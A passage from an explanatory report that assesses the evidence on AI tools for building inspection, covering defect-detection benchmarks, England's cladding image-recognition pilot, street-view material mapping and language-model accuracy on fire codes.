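The high naming scores came from an easy question. The prompt listed the four possible types, so a model that named all four every time would have had perfect recall. Between a quarter and nearly half of the types these six models named were not in the picture.

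Locating defects was much harder than naming them. Gemini 3 Pro had the best F1, 0.42, but it found only 53% of the defects, and 64% of its boxes were wrong. The Qwen model with the best recall for naming defects could hardly locate any. The questions came in one conversation, so early mistakes carried forward into later answers, and some models drew a box in the right place with the wrong label.

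The models also counted defects poorly. The best was off by an average of 0.6 defects for each type, and several were off by about one. The paper's discussion describes Claude Opus 4.1's crack counts as near-perfect, with an error of 0.06, but the results table gives an error of 1.12. The models were better at describing how defects lay in relation to each other, such as whether one overlapped another, and Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 0.84.

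In a separate task, five image-editing models had to paint the defect white and everything else black. The best had a mean IoU of 0.74, which is thin evidence for Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that general models can rival specially trained ones. Some models returned coloured textures instead of a black-and-white outline, so the team cleaned up the output and scored it only inside areas already known to contain a defect. A model would therefore have lost nothing by painting cracks all over the sound part of the wall. The team also did not run any specially trained model on the same images.

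DefectBench has a more basic gap, because it apparently contains no images of undamaged walls. Every test image came from one of the four defect classes, the paper describes no defect-free images, and the models had no way to answer "none". At least one of the source datasets has a category for undamaged surfaces, so suitable photographs existed.

DefectBench has no photographs of sound surfaces, so its results cannot be used to calculate specificity. Its precision figures reflect cases where a model calls a stain a crack, but not cases where it finds a crack in a clean wall. This matters because most photographs in a survey show nothing wrong. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show a defect, a tool that flags 98% of the defective ones and 30% of the sound ones would raise 49 correct flags and 285 false ones. DefectBench results could not distinguish this tool from an otherwise identical one that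 never flags a clean wall.

The labels are also very uneven:

| Class | Defect | Number labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Crack | Linear crack | 2,042 |
| | Map cracking | 80 |
| Material loss | Spalling | 906 |
| | Peeling | 51 |
| Surface stain | Leakage stain | 803 |
| | Corrosion | 254 |
| | Rust stain | 21 |
| External fixings | Plant growth | 221 |
| | Surface dirt | 119 |
| | Graffiti | 30 |

Linear cracks make up 45% of the labels, and rust stains less than 0.5%. If the test images have the same mix as the full set, they contain about seven rust stains, too few for a useful recall figure. The team tried to balance the test by class, but a class score can still depend almost entirely on the most common defect in that class. Structural bulging, which can come before a wall collapses, is on their list of defects but has no count.

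This imbalance begins in the public data. Four of the 12 source datasets contain only cracks. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and much larger collection, mostly of European bridges, in which cracks make up 59% of the 103,827 labelled defects and cracks with mineral deposits from seeping water make up 1.6%. The collection leaves out photographs without defects, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms on sound structures either.

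### Detectors built for the job

Detectors trained on thousands of labelled defects are much better at locating them than general vision-language models. Farronato and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same photographs, using the stricter version of mAP. For drawing boxes around defects, the best trained detector scored 0.36 and the largest version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.024. Outlining defects was harder. The best score was 0.24 over all defects and 0.09 for cracks, partly because thin shapes score badly on overlap.

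Some of the DefectBench researchers ran one of the more useful tests on buildings. For *Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026) flew drones around 112 residential buildings and tested several detectors on 300 images. The best single detector by F1 found 59% of the defects, and 70% of the boxes it drew were correct. When the team combined several detectors and had a vision-language model choose between their answers, the share of defects found rose to 63%, but F1 fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64.

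Even these figures may overstate how well the tools perform. The team had filtered out photographs with too many pipes, windows and air conditioners, which are common causes of false alarms, and the detectors still mistook structural edges for cracks. Three existing models drafted the labels for the crack outlines, and two engineers corrected them. The team then tested the same three models against those labels, which probably raised their scores.

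Yang, Li and Liang (2026), in *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening*, used 674 pairs of ordinary and thermal drone photographs from five inspection projects, and always tested the detector on projects it had not trained on. Its average precision, at an overlap of 0.5, was 0.82 for windows and 0.63 for vents, but 0.017 for surface cracks. One likely reason is that they reduced the ordinary photographs to match the thermal camera's resolution of 640 by 512 pixels, which would erase hairline cracks. A supplier could make this detector look impressive by demonstrating it on windows, and even its average over all eight categories, 0.29, would not show how poorly it detected cracks.

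Fan and colleagues reported a far better result in Shenzhen, a mean IoU of 88% for cracks. But they took their crack labels from a public dataset, not from the three estates, so the score is probably a poor guide to how many cracks the drone missed there. Mean IoU also usually includes the background, so if the model scored 99% on the background, its IoU on the cracks would be about 77%.

These studies used different photographs, labels and scores, so nobody can rank the tools by their headline numbers. Only 49 of the 203 sources that Liu and colleagues reviewed dealt directly with façades, and few of those included external validation.

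### What a photograph cannot show

A vision-language model may explain a defect convincingly even when it has misread the photograph. *CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models averaged 48% on questions about what was visible, such as the material or the extent of the damage, and the best reached 60%. They averaged 81% on a set that included questions about causes, hazards and repairs. Yuan and colleagues had removed questions that a model could answer without the picture, but they still suspect that general knowledge helped. A sensible diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the model has read the photograph correctly.

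Most of the models tested in CivilBench date from 2025, and the newest in DefectBench are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Later models probably do better, so anyone considering a tool should rerun the tests on the version they would use. Even a better model won't give an engineer all the information they need, because some of it isn't visible in a photograph.

An inspector cannot tell how deep a crack is from its width at the surface. A 0.3 mm crack may stop in the plaster or run right through a slab. Its cause is often just as unclear, since a diagonal crack might come from ground movement that ended decades ago or is still going on. An engineer would look at the building's history and measure the crack again later. Photographs can help with the repeat measurement, but only if the measuring error is smaller than the growth. The software of Rostami and colleagues measured 0.58 mm at two points where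 the width was 0.5 mm, and a slow crack might not grow by 0.08 mm in a year.

Steel can also rust inside concrete before any stain reaches the surface, and concrete or render can come loose while still looking flat. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, a detector using only ordinary photographs found no delamination (layers that had separated from the wall). Adding thermal data raised the average precision (AP) for delamination only to 0.07, and AP for water seepage was close to zero with or without it. Inspectors still find such defects by tapping with a hammer or by using radar and ultrasonic equipment.

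Load is the hardest thing to judge from a picture. To assess a transfer slab, an engineer needs to know its thickness, the steel hidden inside it and how much weight has been added above it since it was built. Engineers get this information from drawings, calculations and sometimes an opening-up inspection. Spalling on the edge of a balcony doesn't necessarily mean the balcony is weak. An overloaded slab may have no marks on it, so a tool that finds nothing in a photograph should report "no visible defect" rather than "sound".

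## Checking what images can show about cladding

A cladding tool has a harder task than a crack detector, because it has to infer what lies behind the surface.

### What the outer face leaves out

Metal composite panels are usually 2 to 5 mm thick, according to the New South Wales Government's public guide *What is combustible cladding?* They come in many colours or plain grey, and builders use them on whole walls, in strips, around windows and on balconies. None of these features shows how readily the core burns. Age is also a weak clue, because aluminium composite panels have been on sale since the late 1980s.

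Render can be even more misleading, because it can make foam cladding look like rendered brick or concrete. In an insulated cladding system, the builder fixes foam to a frame, then seals, renders and paints it. The Australian guide suggests tapping the wall, since foam often gives a hollow thud, but a camera cannot do this test.

Identifying a panel's core is not enough to establish whether a wall complies with the Building Regulations. From summer 2017, MHCLG paid the Building Research Establishment, a testing laboratory, to test samples of cladding from high-rise blocks. The test puts an ACM panel into a category, and compliance depends on both that category and the type of insulation, so one wall can comply while another with identical panels does not. Drawings help, but the National Audit Office's *Dangerous cladding* (2024) reports that councils searching for ACM found materials on buildings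 that differed from those on the plans.

A sharp photograph can still help distinguish flat panels from panels folded into boxes, the form that burned badly in Arconic's tests. Visible rivets usually mean flat panels, while folded panels hide their fixings. A photograph also shows how far the cladding runs up the building and whether it passes close to windows or balconies. An engineer could use this evidence to choose which panel to remove, though street-level pictures will often be too coarse to show rivets.

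### The ministry's image tool

In May 2020, MHCLG gave the data company UrbanTide a one-month, £33,575 contract to find out whether AI and public information could be used to identify the height of residential buildings and the materials in their external wall systems (MHCLG, 2020). The fullest account of the resulting tool is MHCLG's *Safer Greener Buildings Building Image Recognition Tool*, a transparency record from April 2025, when the tool was at version 12 and still a pilot.

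England had no reliable data on building heights or wall materials. Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, listed about 500,000 buildings that might be medium-rise, and the ministry estimated that about 75,000 of them were medium-rise homes. The tool was meant to identify these homes and estimate what their walls were made of, so that officials could approach the owners of suspect buildings and bring them into a funding scheme.

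For each building on the list, the tool fetches a picture from Google Street View. Software removes trees and other obstacles from the image, corrects for the camera's angle and adjusts the shading. One neural network outlines the façade and another finds the windows. A clustering step then groups the windows into rows and counts each row as a storey. If the network misses one window, the tool can still count that storey from the others in the row. The ministry uses the count as a stand-in for height and treats five to seven storeys as medium-rise.

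An image model then estimates the probability of different wall materials. The tool's training data covered about 15,000 buildings, and the wall-material examples came from the ministry's funding schemes and its surveys of high-rise blocks.

MHCLG tested the storey count on 1,000 buildings in Bristol:

| Question | Tool correct | Map data correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of storeys | 60% | 44% |
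| Exact number, difficult modern buildings | 46% | not published |
| Five to seven storeys | 86% | not published |
| Wall material | not published | no such data |

With 1,000 buildings, the margin of error on the 60% is about three points either way, so the tool did beat the map in Bristol. But it did worst on modern buildings, and the National Audit Office notes that cladding was common on new blocks as well as refurbished ones.

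The tool's wrong counts tend to be one storey out, which explains the jump to 86%, since a six-storey block counted as seven is still in the right band. This figure matters most for finding medium-rise blocks, but its meaning depends on which buildings it covers. The ministry's wording suggests that the tool placed 86% of the real five-to-seven-storey blocks in the band and missed the other 14%. If instead the tool was right about whether a building was in the band for 86% of all the buildings, the result could be almost useless. Only 75,000 of the 500,000 candidates are medium-rise homes, so a program that always answered "no" would be right for 85% of the whole list. The ministry did not publish the share of medium-rise blocks in the Bristol sample.

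### The missing figure for wall materials

The tool was meant to find suspect walls, yet the ministry published no accuracy figure for wall materials. The tool may still have been good at this, and officials may well have had figures, since a ministry board approved each stage of the project after seeing results. But nobody outside the ministry can calculate how often the tool is right. Until someone publishes that rate, the tool's estimate may be good enough for choosing which buildings a person looks at first, but it does not justify dropping a building from the list.

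The model may well be less accurate on the medium-rise blocks where the ministry wanted to use it. It learned wall materials from high-rise blocks, which often have different builders, budgets and styles. Some examples came from schemes that pay to replace unsafe cladding, so suspect walls were probably far more common in the training data than on an ordinary street. To separate ACM from other metal panels, the model would have to rely on clues such as a block's age or design, which may not hold for shorter buildings.

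The ministry also says the underlying algorithms have gone through "external validation", by which it means peer-reviewed publication. A journal may have reviewed a general method for finding windows, but that does not replace testing this tool on English buildings outside its training data.

Staff review every building the tool identifies before anyone decides on a further assessment. At the time of the record, the ministry had passed on more than 4,500 buildings and its delivery partner had reviewed more than 2,000. Those reviews could have shown what share of the tool's picks reviewers agreed with, but not which buildings it missed, because reviewers saw only its picks. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen rejected buildings in the same way would have addressed this verification bias.

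The reviewers also have limits. In February 2025 Helen Fisher, who runs the Cladding Safety Scheme at the government agency Homes England, told a House of Commons committee that her staff check heights with tools such as Google Earth and have been trained to look for combustible materials. Someone working this way can see that the tool has mistaken brick for metal, but not that a metal panel has a polyethylene core.

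### Whether a missed building loses anything

MHCLG assessed the tool's impact in summer 2023 and rated it low risk, partly because it thought owners would lose nothing if the tool missed their building. Any owner of a building of the right height can apply for funding, whether or not the tool identified it. The ministry therefore saw no need for an appeals process. The main risks it listed were the costs of development and manual checking.

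This argument is partly right, because a building that the tool misses is no worse off than it would be without the tool. Residents can also report their own building through a "Tell us" service, and Fisher said that Homes England replies within 48 hours to say whether it already knows about the building.

But the argument depends on owners applying without prompting, and officials told the National Audit Office that many had not come forward despite the offer of money. By August 2024, 405 medium-rise buildings had entered the Cladding Safety Scheme, fewer than the ministry expected, and the auditors warned that some buildings might never be identified.

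When Homes England sees cladding on a block outside the remediation programmes, it writes to those responsible every 10 days and can refer the building to local regulators, according to the UK government's *Remediation Acceleration Plan update, July 2025* (2025). Fisher told MPs that the letters became more severe over time. She said about 150 to 200 owners a month were replying to confirm their fire safety assessments, and 30 to 40 buildings a month were moving on to an application. The owner of a missed building gets no letters and may be content with that. The residents lose out, and most of them cannot apply for the money themselves.

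Suppose England has 50,000 medium-rise blocks and 7% of them, or 3,500, have unsafe cladding. Both assumptions are within the ministry's current ranges. If the tool's storey count misses 14% of medium-rise blocks, the tool would exclude about 490 unsafe ones before considering any wall material. The true figure could be higher, because the tool counts storeys less accurately on modern buildings. The ministry's argument therefore holds only if someone else searches the same buildings.

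### What became of the tool

In July 2024, the National Audit Office reported that the ministry was still looking to use AI to help find unsafe buildings. That November, Homes England staff began a national search of the Ordnance Survey records. By March 2025 they had reviewed 212,000 records, covering every building listed with four storeys or more. One building often has several records, so the number of buildings was smaller. By July they had also reviewed 77,854 records of three-storey buildings, well below the tool's height range, which suggests that they did not trust the recorded heights.

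When the chair of the House of Commons committee asked about using AI or Google Earth to find the missing buildings, Fisher described the work of her trained staff and did not mention an image classifier. According to the ministry's record two months later, the plan was still to run the tool on all of England, improve it and run it again. The UK government did not mention the tool in its July 2025 account of how Homes England was finding buildings.

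Homes England also paid the surveying firm e.surv £23,000 for a year's use of an external wall dataset "to identify buildings with cladding" (Homes England, 2025). In *Cladding*, Booth (2025), e.surv's head of data sales, describes a national dataset that the firm built from its surveyors' reports. This may be the same dataset. UrbanTide offers a product for £10,000 a month that it says can identify building heights and wall materials nationwide. The sales listing, UrbanTide's *uReveal*, gives no error rates and does not identify the product as the ministry's tool.

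The ministry does not appear to have announced either the results of a national run or a decision to stop. The most likely explanation is that the human search overtook the tool. Staff reviewed nearly all of the 212,000 records in about four months, and officials had little reason to prefer a classifier whose accuracy on walls they had never published. Homes England has not published an error rate for its reviewers either, so comparing them with the classifier would have been valuable.

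The human search was still incomplete at the end of January 2026, when MHCLG was reporting on an estimated 49–73% of the buildings it expected to need work. Some of the rest were social blocks that it already knew about and was still checking.

### Street-view studies that published their scores

Academic researchers have published accuracy figures for identifying wall materials, but only for the visible surface. In *BMAT*, released in June 2026, Yin, Zhang and colleagues published material labels for 22 million buildings in 73 cities, including London. People first sorted 39,405 street photographs into nine categories, such as brick, glass, metal and stucco (render). The team then trained a vision-language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, on 70% of the photographs and tested it on the rest. It scored an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.66 without this training and 0.77 to 0.82 for older kinds of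 image network.

The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. For a tougher check, Yin and colleagues compared the model's labels with 47,434 records in Overture Maps, an open map database that lists the façade material of some buildings. The labels for each building's latest photograph matched 72% of the records.

The study's abstract instead gives an accuracy of 80%, which counts the model as correct if its label for any year matched the record. The study uses this rule because the map records have no dates, so a record may describe a façade that the owner has since replaced. But a model that answers "brick" for one year and "glass" for another gets two chances to be right, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may switch like this on buildings of mixed materials. The map records also contain errors, so neither figure is exact. For a buyer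 who will get one answer per building, 72% is the safer guide.

The model's most common mistakes would matter in a search for cladding because foam under render can look like concrete. It labelled 7.8% of the concrete façades as stucco and 6.2% of the stucco façades as concrete. It also mislabelled 12% of the metal façades.

Each building gets only one label, for its main material, so a brick block with combustible panels between the windows would normally count as brick. The photographs also show only the side facing the road, and 16% of the London buildings have no label. *Urban-scale facade material mapping from street view images using vision–language models* describes fetching several pictures of each building from different angles, but this helps only where the camera car could drive.

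Earlier results for Britain were weaker. Wang and Han (2024), in *Automated detection of exterior cladding material in urban area*, trained ten models for London and ten for Scotland, then tested the best one for each area on photographs not used in its training. Average accuracy was 76% in London and 73% in Scotland. The six categories were brick, concrete, glass, stone, mixed and others. Because none was specifically for metal or render, even a perfect score would not have shown that the model could find the metal and rendered walls that worry fire engineers.

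Better recognition of surface materials would help, but it would not find every unsafe block. Suppose a model always names the main surface correctly, and it checks 1,000 medium-rise blocks, 70 of which have unsafe cladding. Suppose also that 200 of the blocks are mainly metal or render, including 50 of the unsafe ones. If the model flags all 200, 25% of the flagged blocks would be unsafe, compared with 7% of all the blocks, which is a good reason to inspect the flagged ones first. But the model would still miss the 20 unsafe blocks among the other 800, because their main surface is neither metal nor render.

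Surface labels are more useful for other purposes. In *Publicly accessible data and computer vision for retrofit planning*, Roussel and Gooding (2026) found that public housing data and machine learning were promising for planning energy improvements to London's social housing. A wrong label in that planning might waste a surveyor's visit, whereas wrongly clearing a clad block could leave people living with a fire risk that nobody is looking for.

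### Heat, spectra and samples

Thermal cameras measure the infrared radiation from a surface, so they might seem able to detect insulation behind it. The difficulty is that an insulated wall loses very little heat. The amount by which its outer face is warmer than the air is roughly

*ΔT = U × (T_in − T_out) × R*

where *U* is the rate of heat loss through the wall, *T_in* and *T_out* are the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and *R* is the thermal resistance of the air at the outer surface, about 0.04 m²K/W. With a *U* of 0.2 W/m²K and a 20°C difference between inside and outside, the face is only 0.16°C warmer than the air. A wall that loses heat half as fast again would be 0.24°C warmer. The difference between the two, 0.08°C, is close to the smallest that a good thermal camera can detect, and sun, wind or reflections from shiny metal can easily swamp it.

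Heat loss also does not show whether the insulation burns. About 100 mm of polyisocyanurate foam insulates as well as 160 mm of mineral wool, which does not burn, so the two walls would look the same in a thermal image. Where outside air flows through a cavity behind the panels, it carries away much of the heat that would otherwise reach the surface. Thermal images are better at showing damp or gaps in insulation, though adding them did little to improve the drone-based detector that Yang and colleagues tested on hidden delamination.

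Suppliers combine thermal data with other scans, so buyers should check which part of the result an accuracy claim covers. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Next Gen building data assets making headlines* promotes a service called BESS that records cladding finishes and relative thermal performance, with accuracy of better than 2 cm. That figure can only describe the dimensions of the building model, not whether the service identifies the cladding correctly. The page also says BESS is not meant to replace in-person visits.

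A hyperspectral camera measures light in many narrow bands. Plastics absorb some infrared wavelengths more than others, so the camera may be able to identify a bare piece of polyethylene. On a finished panel, however, the core is behind metal, which blocks the light, and the outside usually has a coat of paint that is itself a plastic, so the camera would measure the paint. A supplier who offers to identify cladding this way should show results for finished panels whose cores a laboratory has tested, including pairs with the same paint and different cores.

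Handheld instruments do better than images once someone has exposed the core. An infrared spectrometer can usually identify the plastic on the spot, but many fire-retardant panels also contain polyethylene, mixed with mineral filler, and how well they burn depends on the proportions. A laboratory can settle this by burning a small sample and measuring the heat it gives off.

A sample is firm evidence only about the panel it came from, because a contractor may have used a different product higher up or on a later phase of the building. Image models could map where the colour, sheen or joint pattern of the panels changes, so that samples are taken from each area and not just from the panels that are easiest to reach.

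## Checking what language models can do in fire risk assessment

Much of a fire risk assessment is reading and writing, which suits language models, and people in fire safety already use them. In *AI can support the fire service*, Johnson and Marshall give examples such as organising code research, summarising the requirements for a type of building and writing inspection checklists. Johnson and Marshall, who are regulatory specialists at the American safety-testing company UL Solutions, describe most of this use as informal, with no written policy or training.

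In fire risk assessment, language models are mainly used to answer questions about fire codes, check drawings or documents against rules, look for hazards in photographs, and draft the assessment itself. The most detailed tests cover questions about fire codes, which are the easiest to mark.

### How a tool answers a code question

A general chatbot can answer from whatever it absorbed in training. Specialist tools usually search the code first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, which *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) applies to building codes. The developer cuts the code into short passages, and software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and scores each passage by how closely the two lists match:

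*similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)*

Here *q* is the list for the question and *d* is the list for the passage. The tool then gives the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, to a language model and tells it to answer from them and cite them.

Either step can fail. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested both on South Korean fire law. They divided 131 laws and regulations into 4,467 passages and collected 876 real questions that the National Fire Agency had answered with citations to the relevant law. The better of two modern search models put 54% of the necessary passages in its top ten results and 73% in its top fifty, so a language model that read all fifty would still lack about a quarter of the law it needed.

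The search fails partly because fire rules refer to one another. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a status that can make sprinklers compulsory. The fire decree sets the test but leaves the definition of floor area to a separate building decree. That decree doesn't mention windowless storeys, so a similarity search ranks it low. Chae and colleagues also made the software follow cross-references, but this raised the better model's top-ten figure by only one point.

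To test the answering step, they wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each needed two linked provisions. Given both provisions, five models answered correctly 79–86% of the time. The team then withheld one provision and told the models to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was insufficient. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 72% of the time, and four models with downloadable weights did so 43–54% of the time. When the models chose another answer, some of those answers may have been right from memory, since the models scored 56–67% with no documents, but an assessor could not have traced them to a clause.

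Suppose a search finds all the necessary law for 75 out of 100 questions, and GPT-4o performs as it did in this test. It would answer about 64 of the 75 correctly and 11 wrongly. Of the other 25, it would decline to answer 18 and give unsupported answers to 7. The user would get 82 answers, 18 of them wrong or unsupported.

Extra training on legal text made two of the models more accurate when they had the full law, but less likely to report that something was missing. A model advertised as "trained on fire law" may therefore be more likely to guess when information is missing. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better, but a buyer can easily repeat the test by removing a document and checking whether the tool reports the gap.

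### How well models know a fire code

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer corrected them, keeping only those that two experts accepted. This left 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open ones. Practising architects and fire engineers marked the open answers of four models, one of which was tested both with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode.

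| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, Hong Kong not mentioned | Open questions: accuracy | Open questions: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86% | 81% | 66% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning (Google) | 89% | 86% | 64% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 89% | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 81% | 79% | 58% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 76% | 73% | 57% | 67% |

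xAI's Grok, which could search the web, had the best multiple-choice score, 90%. The paper calls the model Grok-4 but lists its identifier as "grok-beta", so it is unclear which version was tested.

The 66% accuracy on the open questions includes partial credit, so it is not the share of answers that were right. Raters gave 100% for a fully accurate answer, 90% for a small slip, 80% for citing a real but irrelevant clause, 60% for leaving out something critical, 30% for made-up content and 0% for misunderstanding the rule. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had a major problem. Every model also scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear writing is a poor sign that the content is right.

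The team also tried four automatic scores that compare an answer with a reference answer, such as BLEU and BERTScore, but none tracked the experts' accuracy marks. A supplier who quotes one of these scores has therefore shown very little about whether the tool gets the code right.

No architect or fire engineer took the test, so the results can't show whether the models did worse than a working professional. The expert raters also often disagreed. The team dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the raters' marks were too far apart, and agreement on the rest was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some raters marked more harshly because they knew the answers came from AI. A fairer test would include answers from assessors who had the code open, and would not tell raters who wrote each answer.

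The multiple-choice scores look better, but small error rates add up over a whole assessment. An assessor who asks 20 questions of a tool that is right 90% of the time can expect about two wrong answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 12%.

### Typical errors

A tool may quote a rule that is no longer in force. South Korea replaced its fire safety code with two new ones in 2022. Chae and colleagues found that search engines often still ranked the old pages highest, and that models trained on older text gave obsolete requirements. Johnson and Marshall worry about the same problem with large battery installations, where the rules have changed quickly as fires exposed weaknesses in early designs.

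Approved Document B is the government's guidance on meeting the fire safety parts of the Building Regulations in England. Its official page, *Fire safety*, offers a 2019 edition that incorporates amendments from 2020, 2022, 2025 and 2026, collated with amendments for 2029. A tool that searches this file without checking dates could present a 2029 rule as if it already applied.

The tool might also use the wrong document. Approved Document B is mainly about building work, whereas a fire risk assessment covers a building in use, which may be sixty years old. HSE's *Review of Approved Document B*, a consultation that closed in June 2026, proposed clarifying when the guidance applies to existing buildings. A chatbot asked about a 1960s staircase could easily quote the width for a new one, making it seem that the owner is breaking the law.

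Omitting the jurisdiction causes similar mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues left Hong Kong out of the multiple-choice prompt, scores fell in 12 of 14 set-ups, and the average drop across all 14 was 2.5 points. The drop may be small because many fire rules are alike everywhere. But an assessor in Leeds who doesn't mention England may get an answer based on American or Scottish rules, and it will probably look reasonable.

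When a language model cites an invented clause, an assessor can catch the error by looking up the citation. A real clause that doesn't support the answer takes longer to spot, because the assessor has to read it and judge whether it applies.

Exceptions and thresholds are harder still. One of the Hong Kong questions is about a restaurant for 80 people whose main exit door opens inwards. This is not allowed, because doors serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape. A model that had learned only that "exit doors open outwards" would get this question right, but would wrongly fail a café for 20 with the same kind of door. *Triple-Phase Precision Control for Fire Safety Regulations Retrieval Combating LLM Hallucination Risks* (2026) also identifies strict numerical requirements as a weak point of language models. A buyer's test should therefore include pairs of questions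 on either side of a threshold.

### Drawings, photographs and drafts

Software was checking drawings against rules long before language models. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) describes how experienced staff originally checked drawings by hand, and how programmers later wrote individual rules into software that reads digital building models. This software applies a rule the same way every time, but somebody has to program each one. A language model can work from the written rule, but it may interpret the rule differently from one run to the next.

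Some researchers combine language models with other software. In *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025), language-model agents call COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's program for checking buildings against energy codes. *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking* (2025) pairs a door detector with a language model to count the facilities on a plan. I think this design is better for fire rules, because an engineer can test separately whether the tool read a door's width correctly and whether it applied the right limit.

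Public evidence is scarce for English rules. *AI4Fire* (2026), a study of language models mainly about wildfire, also searched for test material on building fires. It found no public test set for RegCheck, which tests compliance with Approved Document B, although the guidance text is free to reuse. It also found that nothing had been released for FireSpec, which covers drafting fire protection specifications.

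To assess photographs, a model must recognise what they show as well as know the safety rules. Adil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction*, turned safety guidelines into questions and gave them to a vision-language model along with pictures of building sites. This helps with a weakness identified in *General Hazard Detection* (2026), which says most such work aims at general image understanding and pays little attention to the safety rules themselves. The rules matter because whether a pushchair in a corridor is acceptable, for example, may depend on the landlord's policy, the width of the corridor and how people would escape.

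Language models are still limited in how well they interpret images. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have reached an F1 score of 0.93 from a structured text description of a laboratory scene, but 0.85 from the image alone. CivilBench and DefectBench showed a similar weakness with damaged structures and façades. These results are only a rough guide to how models would perform in the stairwells of blocks of flats, where a fault such as a door that fails to latch may not show in a still picture.

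Owners are probably most tempted to use language models to write complete fire risk assessments, but none of these evaluations graded one, so this use has the least evidence behind it. A useful test would give the model an assessor's notes with some parts left out. If the notes do not mention the bin store, the draft should state that nobody inspected it. If the draft instead reports "no significant hazards" there, the model has repeated the failure that Chae and colleagues found, in a document the owner must act on.

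Drafting tools could still help assessors follow up recorded hazards, as Grenfell Tower's assessor, Carl Stokes, failed to do. A language model could list every action from the last five assessments and prompt for evidence that each is complete. An assessor can check the list against the old reports in minutes, and if it missed an item, the building would be no less safe than if nobody had looked.

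### CASI and other products

The best-known specialist tool is CASI (Codes and Standards Intelligence), from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes many of the codes used in the United States. OHS Online (2026) reported in January that NFPA had added the assistant to its online library of more than 300 codes and standards. Users ask a question in ordinary language and get a summary with citations to NFPA's own text.

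Jim Pauley, NFPA's president, told the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings that users can trust CASI's information because it is "grounded in official NFPA information". Official sources reduce the risk of an answer from a stray web page, but answers can still be wrong, as the Korean models' were 14–21% of the time even when they had exactly the right passages. NFPA does not appear to have published an error rate for CASI. An English assessor would also have to remember that CASI's codes are not English law.

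FireCodes AI, another American product, ties its answers to the code that each state has adopted. *How FireCodes AI Enhances Fire Code Accuracy*, a blog post by its maker, gives a good list of errors, including the wrong edition, a missing exception and a rule for a different type of building. The maker concedes that references to the source do not guarantee perfection. However, it bases its claim of better accuracy on how the tool works and does not appear to have published any test results.

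Either company could fix this cheaply by publishing a few hundred questions with its tool's answers and the marks independent inspectors gave those answers. Until then, buyers should run the same kind of test on their own questions and record the tool's version, because suppliers can change the underlying model without changing the product's name.

### A flat-entrance door

Suppose an assessor photographs the entrance door of a flat, open and closed, and finds an undated certificate in the landlord's files. The certificate describes an FD30S door, which has smoke seals and should resist fire for 30 minutes. The assessor gives the photographs and certificate to a vision-language model, which drafts this finding: "The certified FD30S door has no self-closing device. Fit a new closer."

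The door closer matters because a resident escaping a fire may leave the door open, letting smoke fill the corridor that everyone else needs. The draft's advice is sensible, but some of its findings are much better supported than others.

| Finding | What the model can support | What needs a visit or better records |
|---|---|---|
| The closer is missing | No closer is visible in the photographs | Open the door and let go, since some closers are hidden in the door or frame |
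| The certificate is undated | Yes, if the scan is complete and readable | Check the original if part of the page is missing |
| The certificate covers this door | Only that the descriptions match | Find a label on the door, or an installation record that names the flat |
| The gaps are small enough | Only that a gap looks large | Measure around the frame with a gauge |
| The seals are sound | Seals are visible on the edges in the picture | Check every edge for damage, paint and missing lengths |
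| The door resists fire for 30 minutes | Nothing from the photographs | Trace the door to its maker and test evidence, or get a specialist's opinion |

The Institute of Fire Safety Managers' *Fire Risk Assessment Practice Guide* (2025) gives 4 mm as the maximum gap between door and frame. A photograph without a scale cannot show whether a gap is 3 mm or 5 mm. The guide also describes the assessment as a visual inspection, normally done without special equipment. The assessor acknowledges certificates from competent manufacturers, installers and maintainers but does not fully review their work, so a human assessor might also have accepted the undated certificate. A model told to check every certificate for a date, a signature and a flat number could be more consistent than a tired assessor recording 80 doors, though even a complete certificate can be false or out of date.

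The word "certified" in the draft is a problem because it turns a loose match between a photograph and a document into a statement about the door, which the next assessor may rely on. A better draft would be: "No closer is visible. The file contains an undated FD30S certificate that does not identify this flat. Test whether the door closes by itself, and establish which door the certificate covers." An assessor can ask for this format by prompting the model to name the photograph or document behind each finding and to write "not established" where it has none.

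The model can suggest how urgently a faulty door needs repair, but the assessor has to decide. The urgency depends on who lives on the corridor, whether there is another stair and how many other doors have the same fault.

### Fire bodies for and against

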